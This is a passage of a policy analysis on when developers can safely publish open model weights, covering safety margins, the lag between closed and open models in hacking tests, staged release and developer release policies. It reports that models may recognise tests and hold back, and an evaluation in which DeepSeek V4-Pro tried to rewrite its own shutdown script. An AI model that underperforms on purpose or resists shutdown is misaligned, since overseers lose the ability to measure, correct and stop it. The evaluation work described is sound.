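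Requiring a safety margin is more practical than requiring proof of safety beyond doubt, which would prevent developers from ever publishing a capable model. The margin is the documented distance between a model's assessed risk and a level that its developer or a government has declared unacceptable. It should be larger when the test is weaker.

Suppose a government sets the limit at 50% success in a simulated attack on a company network, and a model succeeds in 30% of attempts after worst-case fine-tuning. It is 20 points below the limit. With invented allowances for each source of error, the required margin might look like this:

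| Reason for the margin | Points needed after 40 attempts | Points needed after 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | 17 | 5 |
| Others may fine-tune the model better | 5 | 5 |
| The model may recognise the test | 3 | 3 |
| Tools may improve over two years | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 19 |

The first row comes from the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 47% for 12 successes in 40 attempts and about 35% for 120 in 400. The developer should withhold the weights after 40 attempts but may publish them after 400, even though the model and its success rate are the same. A developer that wants to publish can therefore benefit from testing more thoroughly. Adding up the allowances is crude and probably too cautious, since the worst cases are unlikely to all occur together.

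The other rows are harder to fill in. To estimate the second, a developer could pay an outside team to try to beat its own score. OpenAI tried several additional ways to improve gpt-oss's hacking, and none added more than four points. That suggests a small allowance, but OpenAI designed all of these attempts itself, and an attacker may think of something else. The allowance should also have a retest date, because training methods improve and people publish new data that an attacker could use.

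A model may also recognise a test and hold back, so its score understates what it would do for a real attacker. Worst-case fine-tuning should reduce this problem because it trains the model to do as well as it can, but may not eliminate it. Testers can compare the model's scores on obvious tests with its scores on tests that closely resemble ordinary work, and make the margin at least as large as the difference. This comparison will miss the problem if the model recognises both kinds of test. In that case, the developer should repeat the test when researchers have better ways to detect holding back, and treat a low score as less reliable until then.

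The tools used with a published model keep changing after release, even though its weights stay the same. In OpenAI's study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing, so a better search tool alone could make the same weights more useful to someone misusing them. The margin has to cover the improvement expected before the next test. For a hosted model, that might mean six months of improvement, after which the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model. For published weights, the margin should cover as many years as people are likely to keep using the model, because the developer can't recall the weights, whatever later tests show.

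Retesting published weights is still worthwhile. If an old model turns out to be more capable than anyone thought, a government can tighten checks on laboratory materials or warn software companies, and other developers can correct the baseline against which they measure their own models. Setting a retest date also protects openness, because a developer that withheld a model over an uncertain result would have to retest it, and might find with a better test that it can be released.

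Casper and colleagues warn that worst-case tests are expensive to run across the thousands of modified models now in circulation. A regulator with a limited budget could start with the most capable original models and with variants that people have trained further in biology or hacking. It could then retest the rest only when a new tool or method raises the scores of that first group.

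## How much warning do closed models give?

Tests of an open-weight model after publication come too late to affect its release. An agency can test the model earlier if the developer cooperates or offers a hosted version first, but it may have only days to act. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, opened Kimi K3 to users as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company allowed 12 days between the two steps for its stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and November. In that time, an agency would have to test the model, decide what to do and put the decision into effect.

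Closed models can give months of notice because they usually reach a new level of capability first. In hacking, the most capable models that AISI has tested since 2023 have consistently been closed. If a closed model crosses a threshold in April and open-weight models tend to follow five months later, a government that treats the April result as its trigger has until about September to act. NTIA calls this lead time the "policymaking runway". Its value depends on how long it is and how much it varies.

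### Measuring the lag

AISI's July 2026 study used two kinds of hacking test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, and each model had five attempts at each task. A technically trained person with little security experience could typically solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest called for at least ten years' experience. The second kind used simulated company networks. In one of these, The Last Ones, an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attacked it ten times, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

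AISI calculated an open model's lag by finding an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between their release dates.

| Open-weight model | On the short tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

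The published lag of 4 to 7 months applies to GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the network test, where it did worse than a closed model that was not the best at hacking in its time. The leading open-weight model matters most for warning time, because someone planning misuse needs only one model. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so defenders now have two or three months less to prepare.

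AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker may care more about money. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, but for such tasks the practical lag could be shorter than the measured one.

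AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It trusts the network results less than the short-task results, since it had only a few networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not follow a long plan. No defenders watched the networks, and the study covered only hacking.

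### Kimi K3, a few days before publication

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 while it was available only as a hosted service. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before the planned deadline for releasing the weights. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards so that refusals would not hide their capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

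Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it six and seven times.

The testers also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The top American models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

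Whether these results would have set off a trigger depends on how its authors had defined success.

| Threshold | Kimi K3's result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Any success: completes the network attack at least once | 1 of 10 | Yes |
| Reliable success: completes it in at least half of attempts | 1 of 10 | No |
| Parity: matches the best closed models | Step 17 against 28.5 | No |

"Any success" gives the earliest warning, which suits a trigger that only starts preparations. Reliable success is closer to what an attacker needs on a closely monitored network, where repeated failures would attract attention. Parity is a poor measure of danger, because an open-weight model could become much better at hacking without catching up with closed models.

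The lead time also depends on whether the threshold is any success or reliable success. Claude Mythos Preview could already complete the attack when Anthropic announced it in April and offered it only to selected organisations. Kimi K3 completed the attack in July, less than four months later, though not as reliably as the best closed models. A government that had set its threshold at any success would have had less warning than AISI's upper figure of seven months.

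### What one success in ten can show

With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate runs from about 0.3% to about 45%. A model that succeeds once in 400 attempts would occasionally do this well, and a model that succeeds nearly half the time would occasionally do this badly. More attempts would narrow the range, as these invented results with the same 10% success rate show:

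| Attempts | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 40 | 4 | 3% to 24% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |

Ten attempts are enough for some decisions. A single success shows that the model can complete the attack, and a model with a true success rate of 50% would have about a 1% chance of doing as badly as Kimi K3. But if the threshold were 25%, a model exactly at the threshold would succeed at most once in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests. The average step reached is more informative than the number of full successes because it also includes how far the failed attempts got.

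Extra attempts are cheap, since 90 more would cost about $4,100 at GLM-5.2's estimated price. For Kimi K3, time and access were probably scarcer than money, because the way it was hosted meant UK AISI and CAISI could run only selected tests.

The zero in 41 is also only limited reassurance. If the flaws were a random sample of similar ones, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. In October, *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reported that another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could produce working attacks on a browser.

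### Measurements since August

Two newer studies of hacking ability put the lag in the same range. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

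*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on one of the networks and Mythos 5 in two. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 7% to 65% and 3% to 56%, so either model could be considerably better than the other. Neither could complete AISI's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already beaten. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

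AISI published this comparison 34 days after the weights were released. It could still help defenders prepare, but a trigger that depended on it could not have affected the release.

Outside hacking, the lag varies more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of general capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's measurements, reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

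Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore about two months behind in general capability and about five in hacking, so a government cannot assume that one lag applies to every risk. Biology is the most worrying gap in the evidence. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports an informal comparison in which an expert graded answers to a question about preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and a DeepSeek model each scored 85%, Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question cannot establish a lag, but the result is a reason not to count on five months of warning in biology.

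### Why the next lag may differ from the average

Researchers can measure a lag only after an open-weight model catches up, so the average lag leaves out advances that no open-weight model has matched yet and mostly describes older ones. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced a new kind of reasoning model in September 2024, and open-weight models had still not matched it on one benchmark 11 months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they can see.

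AISI similarly warned in July that its lag figures did not predict how soon open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking it had recorded. The December comparison partly answers that question. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 about seven months after Mythos Preview appeared, and Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* Mythos Preview's jump therefore gave defenders little or no extra time.

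Closed models give no warning if an open-weight model is the first to reach a dangerous level. Open-weight models can also improve suddenly. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 about two months earlier (KrASIA, *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*), although both used the same base model. Its developer says it did not train GLM-5.3 specifically for hacking. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

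The lag may depend partly on how much open developers learn from closed models' answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 did poorly on exploits because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival could not train on the answers. If so, better filters would lengthen the lead time as well as stop some misuse. But GLM-5.3's jump came within weeks of the Kimi K3 tests, so the extra time may be short.

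Extending the trend is no safer than relying on the average. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap in general capability and projected that the gap would close on that date. On December 3, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days using a related index.

### Is there enough time to act?

A government has to confirm the closed model's result, choose a response and put it into force, and defenders then need time to use the warning. Suppose the steps take this long, counting from the closed model's release:

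| Step | Time needed | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Test the closed model and confirm the result | 3 weeks | Week 3 |
| Agree on a response | 6 weeks | Week 9 |
| Put the response into force | 4 weeks | Week 13 |
| Repair vulnerable software | 9 weeks | Week 22 |

With a lag of seven months (about 30 weeks), everything is ready two months before the weights appear. With a lag of four months (about 17 weeks), the response is in force but the repairs need five more weeks. If a dangerous capability reached open weights in 64 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability did, the weights would appear just as officials agreed on what to do.

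The durations are invented, but some real ones are similar. SecureBio received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report 18 days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Repairs take longer, and Aspen Digital, a policy organisation, reports that the median time to fully fix a flaw on the US government's list of exploited flaws has risen from 32 days to 43. By late May, Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about an estimated 530 serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The maintainers had fixed 75, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

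Agreeing on the response in advance would save the most time in this example. If officials needed one week instead of six, the repairs would be finished in week 17, just within a four-month lag. The repairs could also begin without waiting for officials, as soon as testers confirmed the result, and would then be finished in week 12. Aspen Digital would put most of the effort into repairs, because it expects restrictions on closed models to achieve less as downloadable ones catch up.

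Earlier access to closed models would help too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio received it, so a government with the same access could have finished testing before the three weeks in the table began. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for American companies to share models with the government up to 30 days before release.

A government can also gain time by setting a lower threshold for closed models. Since 2024, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months, according to Lyptus Research figures reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If the danger point is a task that takes an expert 20 hours, models should reach a 10-hour trigger almost six months earlier. The lower threshold will also cause more false alarms, and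 a model could jump past both levels at once. It therefore best suits responses that are useful even after a false alarm, such as repairing software and preparing tests for the next open-weight model.

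## Can staged release supply the missing evidence?

A developer can also gather evidence about its own model through staged release, which means widening access in steps and taking each step only if the previous one went well. The idea became well known in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months.

### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 could continue a short prompt for several fairly coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

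*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes other motives. Some OpenAI staff wanted researchers to practise holding models back before doing so really mattered. They had also noticed Google researchers writing about generating long, realistic articles, and wanted to shape the discussion before another company published a similar model.

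| Version (parameters) | Weights published | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | A list of possible misuses |
| 355 million | May | A plan to publish in stages and work with outside researchers |
| 774 million | August | People found the text almost as credible as real news, and detection software was too inaccurate |
| 1.5 billion | November | Only slightly more credible text than the 774-million version, and no strong evidence of misuse |

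Between stages, OpenAI watched how people used the published versions and gave four research groups access to larger ones. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could recognise the model's text.

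Some findings were worrying. In one group in a Cornell study, 72% of people judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In August, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It published the largest model in November, although its own detector caught about 95% of that model's text.

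OpenAI said the last step in its staged release seemed small. People gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version, released in August. But the 355-million-parameter version, released in May, had scored 6.07, so the increase since May was more than four times the increase since August.

### The missing pass mark

OpenAI never set a pass mark for GPT-2, so nobody can say whether it passed. In August the company warned that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plans, but it did not specify how much misuse or which findings. The largest model would have failed a requirement of 99.9% detection but met a requirement of no strong evidence of misuse, although OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

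EFF, a digital-rights group, had also complained in February that OpenAI had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment and had "no date or plan for final release". OpenAI's May announcement partly answered the second complaint but gave no criteria. A senior employee told Shevlane that a colleague had warned in April that they were "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions. OpenAI's account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), acknowledged an "urgent need" for principled ways to decide.

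Many AI researchers objected for other reasons. According to CSET, they suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity and thought it was damaging scientific openness, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment. Several companies, including Hugging Face and Israel's AI21, held back their own large models until OpenAI had published.

Two graduate students at Brown University wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get access, so instead of waiting they trained a copy and published it. One of them told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. A team at the University of Washington also built its own model, because it found the access OpenAI offered too restricted for its research. By keeping most researchers out, OpenAI learned less about GPT-2 and gave those researchers a reason to copy it.

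### Which steps can a developer take back?

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the ways of releasing a model from most closed to most open.

| Level | What outsiders get | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | More over time | Depends on the form of each stage |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Yes |
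| Cloud or API | Use by other people's software, sometimes with fine-tuning | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | No |
| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | No |

OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by model size. It published the weights at every stage, so it could not take back any of them. Developers today more often stage access to a single model, hosting it first and publishing its weights later. This lets them study the same model they plan to publish and stop before the irreversible step.

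A developer can also restrict any of these levels to approved people. It can cut off an approved user of a hosted model, but Solaiman considers restricted downloads unreliable because researchers may share the weights with colleagues. If a developer gives the weights to 500 researchers, each with a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39% (1 − 0.999^500).

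A hosted stage can also end early if someone leaks the weights. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights in 2022, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman found no standard length for a stage and thinks serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### What would turn these proposals into triggers?

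Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommends that developers of models at, near or above the frontier start with a hosted or restricted release (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*). It advises them to publish the weights only if no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a "sufficient time period" and they have enough confidence in how they manage the risks. It recommends the longest and deepest testing for models above the frontier.

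To make this a trigger, someone would have to define a sufficient period, a minimum amount of use and a substantial harm. For example, the rule might require 90 days and 3 million sessions without an incident that kills anyone or costs more than $1 million. The amount of use matters because a developer learns little from 90 days without an incident if only 100 people tried the model.

Barrett and colleagues cite xAI's Grok-1 as an example of a model that a company hosted before publishing its weights, but they do not know what safety tests xAI ran. A developer can go through the stages without learning much from them.

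*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has a similar rule, under which developers may publish the weights if they are confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk. It suggests more safety training after the hosted stage, but that would help less with open weights, because users can remove the new safeguards with further training.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access instead of a sequence of release stages. Most models could stay open. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer could let only approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run experiments without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

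The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes. For hacking, an institute might allow open release of models that complete a simulated network attack in fewer than 10% of attempts, restrict those between 10% and 50% to approved researchers, and keep the rest closed. It would also need to limit the number of approved downloads, because each one adds to the risk of a leak. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) avoids that risk for its highest tier by ruling out open weights, while keeping their benefits for the two tiers below.

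### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in important software. It kept the weights closed, so it could still withdraw access. If it had published the weights on a fixed seven-week schedule, about 86% of the serious flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers by late May would still have been open to attack.

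Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses such head starts mathematically. A head start works only if defenders put their protections in place before adversaries get a comparable model from elsewhere and before the developer publishes the weights. If both waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ is the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. The table assumes that defenders need three months on average (μ = 4). Its first column of results uses Commey's baseline for adversaries, and the second uses a wait closer to the recent lag in hacking ability.

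| Head start | Adversaries need about 1.05 years | Adversaries need 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days, as with Kimi K3's hosted stage | 11% | 11% |
| 264 days, as with GPT-2 | 79% | 62% |
| Developer never publishes the weights | 81% | 63% |

An 11-day head start achieves little, and extending a head start beyond nine months adds almost nothing. After that point, defenders gain more by working faster than by getting more time. If they needed one month instead of three, the 62% would rise to 83%.

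Commey also argues that restricting access can hold defenders back for longer than the sophisticated adversaries it is meant to stop. Criminal groups and hostile states may be able to steal a model, copy its abilities or use a foreign one, while a small hospital or a volunteer software maintainer cannot. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute in about 1.05 years on average, and defenders in about 1.43 years. This supports giving early access to many defenders, including small ones. Commey does not conclude that the developer should publish the model, because many less capable criminals have no substitute and would gain the most from a public release.

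### What a hosted stage can reveal

During a hosted stage, the developer will soon notice common misuse, such as spam and fraud, and unexpected uses. It can also count the dangerous requests its filters blocked, which are far more frequent than actual harm. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can watch how quickly people adopt the model at each step.

The developer learns much less about what people would do with the weights. Its filters and monitoring are still working, so a stage with little observed misuse may only show that those safeguards work. Someone planning a serious crime also has good reason to wait until the weights can be downloaded.

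The developer can partly make up for the evidence the filters hide by running blocked dangerous requests on a secure copy of the model without safeguards and having experts grade the answers. This would show how much help those users would have got from the weights. It wouldn't show what more skilled people might ask, or what they could do after fine-tuning the model, so the developer would still need worst-case fine-tuning.

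### The rule of three

Even with perfect monitoring, a hosted stage provides little evidence about rare disasters. If each use independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n uses without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

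| Uses without an incident | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Incidents at that rate in 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A million uses without an incident cannot rule out a harm that occurs once per million uses on average. At that rate, the developer would have about a 37% chance of seeing no incident in a million uses.

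The true limit is usually higher, because the rule holds only if the developer notices every incident. If it notices only one in five, the limit after a million uses with no detected incidents is 15 in a million. If the filters also stop 99% of the harm, the limit for the model without filters is 100 times higher, at 1.5 in 1,000.

The uses must also be independent. A million requests might come from only 20,000 people, and whether a request is malicious depends mostly on who sends it. The effective sample is then 20,000 people, and up to 3 in 20,000 of them could be dangerous. Drug regulators keep monitoring medicines after approval partly because rare side effects pose a similar problem. A developer can't withdraw published weights if monitoring finds a problem, so for catastrophic harms it has to rely mainly on tests of what the model can do.

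### A worked stage gate

The following gate combines these kinds of evidence for a model whose main risk is hacking. The numbers are illustrative. A serious incident is one that kills someone or costs more than $1 million, and a session is one user's continuous work with the model.

| Stage | Minimum duration | Observations | Pass mark | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 4 weeks | 400 simulated network attacks after worst-case fine-tuning | Success rate plus safety margin is below 50% | Success rate alone reaches 50% |
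| Selected defenders, hosted | 8 weeks | Serious software flaws found and repaired | Maintainers have repaired 80% of the flaws | Someone leaks the weights or gives an attacker access |
| Public, hosted | 13 weeks | 3 million sessions, 475 blocked requests rerun without safeguards, and 100 mock misuse attempts | No serious incident, at most 1 rerun gives material help, and monitors catch at least 90 mock attempts | A serious incident, or a second rerun that gives material help |

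If the model passes all three stages, the developer may publish the weights. If a stop rule applies, the developer halts the process, limits access to the hosted model if necessary, and keeps the weights private until outsiders have reviewed the problem. If an observation is missing, the model stays at its current stage. After a year, the developer would have to publish its reasons for holding the model back and set a date for new tests. The gate requires separate decisions on hosting the model and publishing its weights, which DeepSeek's policy already provides for.

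The developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether the model has passed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. The same board could decide whether a model moves to the next stage.

The 475 reruns come from the same kind of calculation as the rule of three. With 300 reruns and no helpful answer, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such requests would get material help. But a model that helps with only 0.1% of them would fail that test about 26% of the time. With 475 reruns and one helpful answer allowed, passing would support the same conclusion, but that model would fail only about 8% of the time.

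The three stages take at least 25 weeks, compared with about 38 for GPT-2 and less than two for Kimi K3's hosted stage. Small developers may need much longer, since a company with 10,000 sessions a day would take 300 days to reach 3 million, while a popular service could do so in days. The board could let such a company replace some of the sessions with more tests, because even 3 million clean sessions provide little evidence about the rarest harms.

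## Which thresholds do developers apply to their own releases?

No neutral board approves releases today, so developers write their own release rules. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, published its rules on December 3, 2026, in *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The Shanghai news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that this was the first time the company had spelled out when it would not publish a model's weights.

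DeepSeek's earlier commitments were vaguer. In December 2024, it joined sixteen other Chinese companies in promising to test for severe threats and be more transparent (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It later completed a risk evaluation of its systems, but Digitimes reported that details of the evaluation's scope and timing were unavailable.

On December 4, 观察者网 noticed that DeepSeek had removed the new document from its website. Its report gave no reason for the removal. Users had already saved copies. It is unclear whether DeepSeek still considers the text final, but the design is worth studying because the company wrote it with open weights in mind.

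### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek tests each model in four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons, from design to use
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception that affects large numbers of people or important decision-makers
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model

According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), testers assess each area by asking what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's tendencies are less reassuring when its weights are published, because anyone can retrain it.

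DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models. Based on this, it places the model in one of three tiers for each area. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

| Tier | The model's ability in one area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The usual safety assessment |
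| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without service-level safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, recorded internally, and approval by the ethics committee |

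A red-line analysis assesses how far the remaining risk is from a level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. If the risk is too high, the company will not go ahead with the release. It may pause, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced they would similarly reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

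Hosting a model and publishing its weights require separate approvals. Before publishing weights in any tier, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service. In an evaluation of V4-Pro that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Testing only the hosted service would have understated how often a downloaded copy does this. Switching off the filters is still a weaker test than worst-case fine-tuning, because the model keeps its refusal training.

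For each risk, DeepSeek records the severity, likelihood and uncertainty, what the release adds, and how much risk has accumulated. Tracking the accumulated risk addresses the objection that small additions compound, but the policy sets no numerical limit on the total.

When DeepSeek releases a model, the model card must confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, list the areas covered, summarise the test results and give the reasons for the release. After release, the company watches for reports of problems. It also counts licence terms and acceptable-use rules among its protections, though it releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict their use.

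DeepSeek argues for continuing to publish weights on the grounds that openness speeds up research and innovation, lets outsiders inspect models, keeps users' data on their own machines and makes users less dependent on any single provider. 赵 reports that the policy is meant to manage the risks of publication while keeping these benefits.

### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has a model that is weak in biology but among the most capable at hacking. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means the model could cause more harm.

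| Area | New model | Strongest downloadable model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 50 | 70 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 30 | 60 | 65 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 48 | 45 | 60 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 20 | 35 | 40 | L1 |
| Average | 42.5 | 47.5 | 58.75 | Not used |

Under the L3 rule for cyberattacks, DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can document a margin between the model's hacking risk and the red line, no matter how weak the model is in biology. It could still approve the model as a hosted service.

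If DeepSeek had used the average instead, the new model would have scored below the strongest downloadable model and needed only routine assessment. According to ChinaTechNews, the reason for grading each area separately is that a model that is behind overall can still lead in one dangerous skill.

The tiers don't settle the hardest judgement, which is how far below the red line a model should score. DeepSeek's policy leaves this to experts and sets no fixed number, according to ChinaTechNews. If the red line were a score of 80, the new model would be 8 points below it. Some experts might consider that sufficient, while others might want 15 points because attackers could improve the model.

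### How OpenAI decided on gpt-oss

OpenAI's main threshold depends on how much harm a model could enable, regardless of what rivals have published. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which applied to gpt-oss, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

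In biology, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a model can't fall below the High threshold merely because other developers have since published something equally helpful. Under its framework, OpenAI may not release a High model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. Few safeguards still work once a model's weights are published, so this rule nearly bans releasing a High model with open weights.

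OpenAI asked whether worst-case fine-tuning could raise gpt-oss to High, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuning had not done so. OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to the biological capabilities of open models, a question closer to DeepSeek's approach.

DeepSeek's tiers would probably have led to a similar inquiry. The fine-tuned gpt-oss would have been at least L2 in biology, and perhaps L3 on the tests where it matched o3, if o3 had been the closed reference. Either tier requires a red-line analysis, which serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's question of whether the model reached High.

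### Meta's outcomes, and what became of them

Meta was the best-known American publisher of open weights when it issued its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The framework starts with catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. Meta then assesses how much a model contributes to a scenario that could produce such an outcome.

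- Moderate: the model gives no significant help, and Meta may release it.
- High: it gives significant help but does not make the scenario possible. Meta keeps it inside a core research team and tries to reduce the risk to Moderate.
- Critical: it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned form of release. Meta stops development.

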